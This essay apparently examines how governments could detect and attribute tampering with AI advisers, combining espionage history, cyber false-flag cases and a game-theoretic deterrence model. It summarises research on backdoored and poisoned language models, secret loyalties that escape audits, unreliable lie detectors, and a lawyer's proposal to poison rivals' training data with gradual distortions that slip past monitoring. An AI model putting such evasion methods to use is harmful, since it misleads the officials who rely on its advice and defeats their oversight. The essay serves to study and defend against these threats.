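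Other work has had some success in getting models to reveal secrets. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to report their hidden objectives. These models often admitted to having a secret objective even when they would not describe it, while the untrained versions almost always denied having one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that several techniques helped auditors uncover secrets such as a keyword or the user's gender. But the models had been given all of these secrets in training or in the prompt, which is not normally true of a sponsor's identity. Even the alteration itself can be hard to identify. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning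 did not expose a model's secret loyalty to a politician unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured.

The polygraph failed to expose Ames, and lie detectors for AI models are not yet reliable either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four and concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. When models were simply instructed to lie, typical accuracy was between 81 and 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When models were trained to hide something, two earlier detectors fell to 50 and 52 per cent, and a new one reached 65. A language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning reached 82 per cent, partly because the test used models chosen because their reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs.

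### Evidence inside the model

Investigators can also examine the model without prompting it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's parameters with those of the trusted model it came from and looks for a token to which the changes respond unusually strongly. In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. If a minister already thought the neighbour's exercise was harmless, an adviser with that backdoor would agree when triggered. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

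A recovered trigger is useful because investigators can test it, as they could test one supplied by a defector. It would point towards a person only if few people could have known the phrase. If the trigger were the secret name of a ministry plan, investigators could list everyone who had seen the plan, but "Quartz ledger:" would give them no such list.

Some of the planted text may also survive in the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so investigators can sometimes get the model to reproduce them. Khilar writes that the paper's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. If a recovered passage is long enough, investigators could trace it to the original web page, and from there to whoever controlled the page. A model usually holds no evidence of who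 altered it, and this is the best exception.

The exception may not cover every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor involved an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 random outputs from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

### How much one piece of evidence is worth

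Suppose investigators in the border crisis have established that somebody tampered with the advice. They put the chance that state X, the neighbour, was responsible at 40 per cent. A new piece of evidence E is L times as likely to turn up if X is guilty as if it is innocent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives

P(X | E) = P(X) × L / [P(X) × L + 1 − P(X)]

P(X) is the probability of X before the evidence E, and P(X | E) is the probability after it. The numbers below are assumed for illustration.

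In this example, investigators start with a 40 per cent probability that X is guilty. A defector then brings a file from X's intelligence service that describes the operation. If such a file is 100 times likelier to turn up when X is guilty, the probability rises to about 98.5 per cent (40 / (40 + 0.6)). If investigators instead find that the injected prompt matches a published one that X's hackers have used, the match might be only 1.25 times likelier when X is guilty, because anybody could have copied the prompt. The probability would then rise to only about 45 per cent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6)).

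Investigators would need about 21 independent clues as weak as the copied prompt to match the file as evidence. They would probably never have that many independent clues, because someone who decided to frame X could copy its prompt, keep its working hours and rent a server in its capital, producing all three clues at once.

The file's value depends on how hard it would be to forge. A factor of 100 could come from a 10 per cent chance that a file like this would reach the investigators if X were guilty and a 0.1 per cent chance if it were not. If a third state is good enough at forgery to raise the second figure to 1 per cent, the factor falls to 10 and the probability of X's guilt to 87 per cent. The risk of forgery is why it mattered that the FBI found several of Hanssen's letters both in the KGB's file and on his own memory card.

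The starting figure matters too. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) argues that attribution depends on what a government expects of each possible attacker as well as on technical evidence. Suppose a second official began at 10 per cent because she thinks X has little to gain. The file would bring her to about 92 per cent, close to her colleague's 98.5. The copied prompt alone would bring her to 12 per cent and him to 45. With evidence this weak, their disagreement would mostly reflect how much each already distrusted the neighbour.

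Investigators of a compromised AI adviser could still find evidence as strong as the file, such as an intercepted order or a payment from X's intelligence service. But they would have to find it by investigating the people who ran the operation, since the model could not supply it.

### When there is no sponsor

The calculation assumed that investigators had already established that somebody tampered with the advice, which is often the harder step. Suppose tampering affects one in 1,000 of the adviser's answers on military questions, and that a tampered answer is badly wrong 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a badly wrong answer resulted from tampering is then only about 1.8 per cent. If the neighbour is behind 40 per cent of such tampering, the chance that it caused this particular answer is about 0.7 per cent. Officials who start by asking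 which state was responsible are assuming that tampering occurred, when a badly wrong answer is usually an ordinary error.

Assuming an ordinary fault can do just as much harm. The computer worm Stuxnet made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year. Baliga and colleagues, citing a 2014 book by Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, write that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers discovered the worm because it had spread to computers around the world. Centrifuges do break, so Iran had a reasonable explanation each time. A slanted adviser would be even harder to notice, because it would show no fault as obvious as a broken centrifuge.

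A human source can also give false advice without working for anyone. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. After the invasion, inspectors found no such laboratories.

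Some people suspected that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, had coached Curveball. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that CIA investigators had found no evidence that this group or any other was directing him. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down the regime. That motive is more flattering than wanting asylum and may not be the whole truth, but he could have acted on either without a sponsor. Because his lies served the group's aims, anyone who looked only at who benefited would have identified it as his sponsor, probably wrongly.

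Investigators of computer intrusions have also suspected a state sponsor when there was none. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that officials at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A real sponsor can exploit such doubts by inventing a lone culprit. In 2016 someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a Romanian hacker who had stolen files from the Democratic Party on his own. American officials later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him.

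### Why AI tampering may be easier to trace than it seems

Large tampering operations need staff, budgets and servers, and information can leak from each. If each person who knows about an operation independently has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it each year, an operation known to two people has about a 5 per cent chance of exposure over five years. The chance rises to 39 per cent with 20 people and 92 per cent with 100. The Social Design Agency's leaked papers fit this pattern, as does Stuxnet. In 2012 The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the United States and Israel had created the worm.

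This argument is strong for a network like Pravda and much weaker for a small operation, since a couple of officers could write 250 documents or add a hidden paragraph to a report. Hershkovitz counts insiders and groups with few resources as plausible poisoners, and notes that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations. A state probably needs enough people to make a leak likely if it wants to slant many models for years, but not if it wants one low estimate during one crisis.

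Digital copies give investigators a more general advantage in the AI case. A year after an analyst's spoken briefing, a minister may remember it only roughly. If a ministry has kept the model, the question and everything the model read, investigators can run the same request thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. Nobody could rerun Montes's 1998 assessment of the Cuban military without her sympathy for Havana. So investigators may be able to show what slanted an AI adviser much more precisely than they could for a human one, even if they never learn who was responsible.

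Spy-hunting has also been less successful than its record suggests, because histories mostly cover spies who were caught. Analysts never identified about half of the Americans behind the cover names in the Venona telegrams, and nobody has fully explained how Moscow came to suspect three Western sources in May 1985. In those cases, investigators knew or strongly suspected which state was responsible but could not find the spy. With a compromised AI adviser, they are more likely to find the planted text but not know which state was responsible.

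## What weak attribution does to deterrence

A government deters an attack by threatening a penalty that would outweigh the attacker's gain. An attacker who expects to stay hidden discounts the penalty, so the threat works only if

chance of correct attribution × penalty > gain

If the neighbour in the border crisis values a slanted estimate at 10 and would lose 40 if penalised, the chance of correct attribution has to exceed 25 per cent to deter it.

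If the ministry notices tampering 30 per cent of the time, traces it to the right state in 40 per cent of those cases and is willing to act in 70 per cent of the cases it traces, the neighbour faces a penalty only 8.4 per cent of the time. The penalty would then have to be almost 120 to deter the neighbour.

Punishing innocent states also weakens deterrence. If the neighbour expects a 30 per cent chance of punishment when it tampers and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't, tampering adds only 20 percentage points to its risk. The added risk reduces its expected payoff by 8, which is less than it gains by tampering.

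### A model with several suspects

The three attribution errors described at the start (false alarm, detection failure and misidentification) come from a game-theoretic model by Baliga and colleagues. The model has one defender and n possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as server addresses or the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing seems wrong. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

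Attacker i gains xᵢ by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. In the border crisis, xᵢ is 10/40, or 0.25. The defender loses K when attacked. Retaliating is worth yᵢ to the defender if the attacker is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if it is innocent, which is a loss because yᵢ is below 1. K is always larger than yᵢ, so the defender would rather prevent an attack than suffer one and punish it. Each attacker knows its own gain but not how eager the defender is to retaliate, and the defender does not know the attackers' gains.

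After signal s, the defender uses Bayes' theorem to work out the probability that i attacked:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

Here γ is the chance that any attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and pᵢ is how often attacker i would use one. The chance of seeing signal s is πᵢ(s) if i attacked and π₀(s) if nobody did. The formula divides the chance that i attacked and produced the signal by the total chance of the signal, including false alarms.

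The defender retaliates against i if yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s). For example, a defender with yᵢ = 0.4 needs to be more than 60 per cent sure. Attacker i attacks if

xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the chance of retaliation against i after signal s. The right-hand side is the extra risk of retaliation that i takes on by attacking. It leaves out the retaliation that i would have faced anyway because of false alarms.

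### How one aggressive state shelters the others

Suppose two states each use 10 per cent of their opportunities to attack, and the evidence shows that an attack happened but not who did it. Each draws half the suspicion. If the first state starts using 30 per cent of its opportunities, the second state's share falls to a quarter (0.1 / 0.4), although its own behaviour hasn't changed.

The change matters even when there is evidence against the second state. Suppose investigators find a clue that is three times as likely if the second state was responsible. Before the first state became more aggressive, the clue would have made them 75 per cent sure of the second state's guilt, but now it makes them only 50 per cent sure. A defender that retaliates only when it is more than 60 per cent sure would have punished the second state before, but would not do so now.

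The second state therefore has reason to attack more often, which takes some suspicion off the first. Although each state's attacks encourage the other's, Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody can improve on alone. If there were two, the attacker whose rate of attack rose by the largest proportion from the first to the second would be more suspect after every signal in the second, so the defender would retaliate against it more. It would then want to attack less, which contradicts the assumption that it attacks more.

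Weak attribution makes it unsafe for a government to concentrate on its most aggressive enemy. If officials assumed that every slanted answer came from Moscow, any other state could tamper with their AI adviser at no risk. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of France hacking the United States while Americans blame Russia.

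The theory is clear, but the evidence that states behave this way is limited to a few cases. Baliga and colleagues point out that Russian hackers used Iranian tools in the Middle East, which fits the model, but they do not test whether other states attack more often when one suspect becomes more aggressive.

### Better attribution can help or hurt

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, whether better evidence helps a defender deter more attacks depends on what the new evidence shows. They wrote about computer intrusions, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation to AI advisers.

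| Change in attribution | Effect on deterrence | Possible equivalent for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks whose author is clear | Helps | Noticing that an adviser relied on a page from a network firmly tied to one state |
| Raising fewer false alarms | Helps | Using an adviser that makes fewer ordinary mistakes |
| Detecting more attacks without changing how well investigators identify the attacker | Helps | A better scanner for hidden instructions |
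| No longer detecting attacks that mainly confuse identification | Helps | Deleting pranksters' copied prompts without raising an alert |
| Detecting more attacks that seem to come from the wrong state | Can backfire | Testing models for slant and blaming whichever state the slant favours |
| Adding near-certain evidence where weaker evidence already led to retaliation | Can backfire | Finding a known group's phrase in some poisoned models and treating its absence as a sign of innocence |

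False alarms may be the easiest problem to reduce. A government that has been wrong about one attack will hesitate over the next. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test.

Ordinary errors do the same damage with an AI adviser. In the earlier calculation, the chance that a badly wrong answer came from tampering was only 1.8 per cent. If the adviser's ordinary error rate fell from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, that chance would rise to about 15 per cent. Making the adviser more accurate would therefore make a badly wrong answer stronger evidence of tampering, even without better tracing tools.

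Detecting more attacks can backfire because new evidence may make it harder to tell suspects apart. Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran as the defender, with Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly recognises the rest. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Iran can be 76 per cent sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, and certain that one that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases.

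Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More Saudi attacks then look Israeli, and Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli drops to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

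A third state can train an AI adviser to prefer Russia as easily as Russia can. If a scanner found many more slanted advisers, officials who used to treat a slant as evidence of its sponsor might have to stop relying on it.

Better attribution can also backfire when there is only one attacker. Suppose the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after 75 per cent of North Korean attacks, and also 25 per cent of the time when there was no attack. In the model's equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use, which they can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the United States sees the traffic without the code, it is now more likely to treat it as a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

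These examples use numbers chosen to show that a backfire is possible, so they don't show how often one would happen. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate, which may be worth some loss of deterrence. A backfire happens only if attackers know roughly what the defender can detect, so in the model a government that secretly improves its attribution can't end up worse off.

### The 2018 Winter Olympics

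The model also predicts which states a false-flag attacker is likely to imitate. Aggressive states are attractive because officials already suspect them. States whose attacks are easy to detect and identify are also attractive, because evidence that points to them is usually correct.

North Korea fitted this description in February 2018, when malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Games. North Korean hackers had attacked Sony Pictures a few years earlier, and security companies knew the hackers' group, Lazarus, for malware that wiped computers.

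Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how the forgery worked. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, in each program, listing the tools used to build it. The header in the file-wiping program was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reports that no other file in Kaspersky's database had the same header. Such a rare match would normally be strong evidence that the same people had built both programs.

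But the header did not match the program. It described a program made with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, while the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist then. Kaspersky's researchers built test programs with different versions of Visual Studio and found that the attackers had used Visual Studio 2010, so somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware.

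Less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, the attackers apparently built another version of the program without the usual hour's delay before it shut computers down. This version had a genuine header. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake one.

This discredited one piece of evidence against North Korea but didn't show who had planted it. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the opening ceremony, found many leads but nothing conclusive. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters in March that attribution was "getting impossible", according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

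He was too pessimistic, as American officials had already told The Washington Post in late February that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced that a grand jury had indicted six officers for this and other attacks. The Independent also quotes a British statement that the GRU had tried to pose as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

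The United States had an answer within about two weeks but took 32 months to bring a criminal charge. A government facing an invasion could use the early answer in private, but would struggle to persuade allies with it. The consequences of the attack do not seem to have worried the GRU much. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, ministers said the GRU later scouted the organisers and sponsors of the Tokyo Games.

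Copying a hidden paragraph would leave fewer mistakes to find than copying a Rich header, because plain text has no internal structure that must match the tools used to make it. The surrounding document may help more, for instance if its properties name a word processor version that could not have produced the file.

### What happened to sponsors that were caught

Past cases involving human spies show what states have done once they knew the sponsor. The largest penalty followed the defection of Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer at the Soviet trade delegation in London whose department prepared wartime sabotage. He had been informing MI5 for several months when police arrested him for drink-driving in August 1971. On 24 September Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred another 15 who were abroad from returning. The government had been considering a mass expulsion before Lyalin defected,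 because it had already identified many of the officials as intelligence officers.

The KGB found it much harder to operate in London after the expulsions, mainly because Britain also capped the number of Soviet officials, so Moscow could not replace the ones it had lost. This reduced the KGB's ability to spy but did not necessarily make it less willing. Geoffrey Prime, who worked for Britain's eavesdropping agency, GCHQ, had been selling secrets to the KGB since 1968 and continued until he left in 1977. He could meet his handlers abroad, where the expulsions made no difference.

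In March 2001, a month after Hanssen's arrest, the United States ordered about 50 Russian diplomats to leave, and Russia expelled the same number of Americans. Russia kept spying on the United States, and in June 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents, several of whom had lived there under false identities throughout the decade. Within two weeks, the two governments exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia.

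Many penalties are smaller still. Even after Ames's arrest, the United States expelled only one Russian diplomat, and Russia expelled one American in return. Eight days after Guillaume's arrest, East and West Germany opened the permanent missions they had agreed to exchange.

Governments tolerate so much espionage because nearly all of them spy, no general treaty forbids it, and a country that expels diplomats usually has the same number of its own expelled. If stealing secrets is worth 10 units to a state and the usual penalty takes away 2, the penalty will not deter it even if attribution is certain. For human spies, small penalties have usually been a bigger obstacle to deterrence than the difficulty of naming the sponsor.

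Baliga and colleagues use the case of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American military networks in the early 2000s by hackers operating through Chinese addresses. Kellogg Insight reports that the hackers took army helicopter specifications and air force flight-planning software, and attributes the lack of retaliation to doubt about who was responsible. But the United States may also have held back because the intrusions were ordinary espionage. Baliga and colleagues' model assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit always gains by retaliating, which the Ames and Guillaume cases make doubtful.

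The closest evidence on whether sanctions deter AI tampering comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. The European Union sanctioned it in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. Its leaked plan to "train" AI platforms dates from January 2026, so the sanctions did not stop the company from planning such work. They may have made it harder to pay for foreign servers and writers, but a contractor that works for the Russian state can do without Western customers.

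These cases show that sponsors resumed or continued similar work after the penalty, but they do not prove that penalties never deter. If Moscow decided not to recruit a spy in 1972, Western archives would have no record of it, and nobody knows how many agents the KGB would have run in London without the expulsions.

In the model, giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence. A harsher option always strengthens it, because the defender would use it only when it was better than the alternatives. But officials who have a milder option may use it when they are unsure, in cases where they would previously have risked a harsher response. Attackers who expect this have less to fear. The problem does not arise if the government would otherwise have done nothing.

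### How much proof the law requires

Governments choose mild penalties partly because such penalties need little legal justification. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a government can expel any foreign diplomat without giving a reason. A government may also end an aid programme or cancel a visit. Lawyers call such unfriendly but legal acts retorsion.

Stronger responses usually depend on the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, including its intelligence services, even when an officer exceeds his orders. It is responsible for a private person's acts only in certain cases, chiefly when that person acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the act as its own.

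Courts have interpreted control strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, even though it had financed, trained and supplied them. That support did not prove that the United States had effective control over the operations in which the abuses were committed. By that standard, the published evidence against TigerWeb falls well short of making Russia legally responsible for the Pravda sites. The evidence against the Social Design Agency is stronger, because its staff waited for approval from the Kremlin, but a court would still ask whether officials had directed the particular operation.

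The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not set a standard of proof. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, partly because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned ships. A victim of content planted to manipulate an AI adviser might use a similar argument against a state that knowingly let someone run the operation from its territory, without having to prove who ordered it. Showing that the state knew would be harder, though, because a government can overlook one company's websites much more easily than a minefield beside a coast it guards.

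The standard was stricter when a state had used force. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. In 2003 the court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence. Much of the evidence investigators are likely to have about a poisoned adviser would be weaker than that.

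Countermeasures fall between retorsion and force. They are acts that would normally be illegal, such as breaking a treaty obligation, but that a government takes to make another state stop an illegal act. A government that takes them against the wrong state has itself broken the law, even if it made an honest mistake.

It is also unclear whether tampering with an adviser in peacetime would be illegal. In *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), a post on Articles of War, a website run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Samuel White argues that data poisoning falls into a legal gap because the law of armed conflict can cover its effects in a war, but the poisoning normally happens before that law applies. Human rights law may forbid some operations that harm civilians. White suggests that general humanitarian principles could be a reason for restraint, but concedes that they would not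 solve the problems of attribution and enforcement.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, presents this uncertainty as an opportunity. He proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of rivals' military AI, including in peacetime. He explains which American laws would allow this, provided the president approves the operation in a formal finding and Congress is told. He does not discuss how much proof a victim would need before responding.

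Conti thinks the most effective method would be to get a human agent into a foreign laboratory, contractor or data archive, and he describes the result as "nearly impossible to attribute". The history of spy-hunting suggests that this is too optimistic, because an agent needs a handler, and either may eventually defect or make a mistake. Conti is giving his personal view, not American policy, but he recommends human agents partly for cases where hacking would be too risky or too easy to attribute. If planners reason like this, the fear of attribution may already deter some operations and push states towards ones that are harder to trace.

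### Acting on less than proof

Courts rarely decide how a government responds to an attack. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats that week, and more than 20 other countries followed with their own expulsions. The police did not name suspects until September.

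An attacker therefore cannot count on safety just because nobody could prove its guilt in court, so attribution can deter without being certain. But investigators of an AI adviser might lack the kind of evidence Britain had. The poison was a rare substance developed in the Soviet Union, and the victim was a man Russia had imprisoned for treason. A slanted estimate from an AI adviser would give officials fewer clues about who was responsible.

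Retaliating whenever there is some suspicion is also a poor policy in the model. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed in a 2010 book that governments should answer for any cyberattack launched from their territory. In the border crisis, a third state could exploit that rule by attacking from a rented server in the neighbour's capital. Deterring more attacks would also raise the share of alarms that are false.

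Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better by committing in advance to a policy that depends on the quality of the evidence. In one of their examples, a defender who decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is moderate or strong. With a binding commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, and it suffers fewer attacks. They also advise making the firmest threats against the states that threats are likely to influence, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

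A policy like this requires officials to leave some probable attacks unpunished. That would be hard to defend after a slanted estimate contributed to an invasion, especially if the public already blamed the neighbour.

### Open secrets

A different objection is that states often know who is behind a secret operation. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability was largely a myth even during the Cold War. They distinguish between whether outsiders can see who is responsible and whether the sponsor admits it. American newspapers reported the CIA's preparations for the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba before it happened. In the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation to help opponents of Egyptian forces in Yemen.

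In 1964 British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove Britain's role, and ideally nobody would even suspect it. It was deniable if there was real evidence of British involvement but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

If most operations are of the second kind, weak attribution is not what prevents a response, and better evidence would not make a government punish an operation it had already decided to ignore. Cormac and Aldrich write that rivals sometimes preferred to keep pretending that operations were secret, because an open accusation would have created pressure to escalate.

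However, many of their best examples are paramilitary campaigns, some with tens of thousands of fighters, which are very hard to hide. They acknowledge that successful secret operations may still be unknown. Sponsors of paramilitary campaigns could also benefit when the target recognised their involvement, because it showed that they were serious. By contrast, tampering with an adviser works only while ministers trust the advice, so its sponsor has good reason to make it "untraceable".

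### Making tampering harder

Governments can also discourage an attack by reducing its chance of success, which political scientists call deterrence by denial. This works even if nobody identifies the attacker. It also makes punishment more effective. In the border crisis, a successful attack is worth 10 to the neighbour and the penalty is 40. If security measures cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, the attack is worth 2 on average, and a 5 per cent chance of correct attribution is enough to deter it.

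Denial may also improve attribution. In the model, when one attacker becomes less aggressive, the others lose some of their cover and attack less too. If simple filters kept out pranksters and amateur activists, there would be fewer other suspects when a state got past them.

A ministry could protect an AI adviser by stripping invisible text from every document, letting the adviser search only approved sources for its most sensitive questions, and having an analyst write down an estimate before seeing the adviser's. The last measure would help against all three kinds of tampering, as long as the analyst had not read the same planted articles. In Articles of War, Conti expects China and Russia to use defences such as checking the supply chain for training data and monitoring models for unusual behaviour. He thinks these defences make a long poisoning campaign harder, but suggests avoiding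 them by introducing small distortions gradually.

Denial is a weaker deterrent when attackers lose little by failing. A spy who fails may go to prison, and his handler may have to leave the country. Sending a document with a hidden paragraph takes almost no money or effort, and the sender can try again the next day. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Good defences would then protect officials from most bad advice without giving the neighbour much reason to stop trying.

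## What weak attribution does to crisis signalling

In a crisis, two governments each try to find out and influence what the other will do. They send diplomats, make speeches, and deploy or withdraw troops. A compromised adviser can distort how a government interprets these moves, and doubt about who compromised the adviser can distort the government's response.

### What makes a signal credible

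In a 1970 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as an ambassador's promise that an exercise will end on Friday. A dishonest government can make the same promise. An index is behaviour that observers think is hard to fake because it is tied to what a state can or will do. Field hospitals stocked with blood near the border would be an index of an attack, since an army on exercise seldom needs them. A government can fake indices too if it knows which ones the other side watches.

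*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) examines how leaders can make a signal believable by making it costly. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a mobilisation. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they later back down, such as promising voters that they will fight.

Suppose the government in the border crisis wants to show that it would fight for a district. The district is worth 50 to a government that would fight and 10 to one that is bluffing. If mobilising the reserves costs 20, a bluffer would not do it even if the neighbour were certain to give way. A government that makes a public promise to fight loses nothing if the neighbour gives way, but might lose 30 in support at home if the neighbour holds firm and it backs down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better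 on average by tying their hands with a public promise, although this creates a greater risk of war.

Both methods work only if the other government sees the signal accurately and knows who sent it. A compromised adviser may keep that government from seeing it accurately, and covert operations are usually designed to hide the sender.

### Solar Sunrise

Ministers in a crisis may have hours to decide, while tracing an attack can take weeks or years. The United States faced this problem in February 1998, in a case of teenage hacking that investigators called Solar Sunrise. Iraq had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from three sites. By 6 February, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf (National Security Archive, 2023).

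According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the search began on the first Monday of the month, when Air Force analysts in San Antonio saw warnings of intrusions into about half a dozen networks. The analysts were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these intrusions followed a pattern. They seemed to come from Harvard and later from institutions in Utah and Texas, and they exploited the same weakness in Solaris, an operating system common at military bases. Administrators had received instructions in December to fix it, but many had not.

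The intruders got into at least 11 Defense Department systems. None was classified, but some held the logistics and administrative data that the military needed to send forces abroad. Investigators found that the intruders had gone through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

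The case against Iraq rested on the timing, the Emirati provider and the systematic choice of military targets. The provider was weak evidence, because the intruders had also passed through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. Their choice of targets may have looked systematic partly because so many bases had left the same flaw unpatched.

Investigators needed court orders to trace the intruders beyond the nearest internet provider, and sought nine. After about three weeks, the trail ended at a house in Cloverdale, California. The intruders were two 16-year-old boys, guided by an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who called himself "Analyzer". One of the boys said he had done it for the power.

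Accounts differ on how firmly officials suspected Iraq, so "suspected" is fairer than "blamed". Baliga and colleagues write that the investigation initially attributed the attacks to Iraq. But *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports Hamre saying that after about a week officials had become convinced it was probably hackers, though the foreign connections left them unsure. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reports that officials said they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the deployment.

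The standoff over inspections eased on 23 February, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq. If Clinton had ordered air strikes in the second week, he would not have known whether Iraq had already attacked American networks.

The Pentagon had made the opposite mistake eight months earlier in Eligible Receiver, an exercise in which National Security Agency specialists played the attackers. In FRONTLINE's interview *john hamre* (2003), Hamre recalled that for the first three days nobody believed an attack was under way. He thought the hardest task was to distinguish an attack from a system breakdown, and that the political situation was an important clue. A state on the edge of war does have more reason to attack. But officials also look harder for attacks in a crisis, so they notice more ordinary faults, and a third party can choose that moment to intervene.

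In the border crisis, ministers can decide whether to call up the reserves without knowing the sponsor. Analysts can set aside the adviser's estimate and make a new one from the original reports, perhaps in a few hours. Deciding what to tell the neighbour in the meantime is harder.

### Discounting warnings and reassurances

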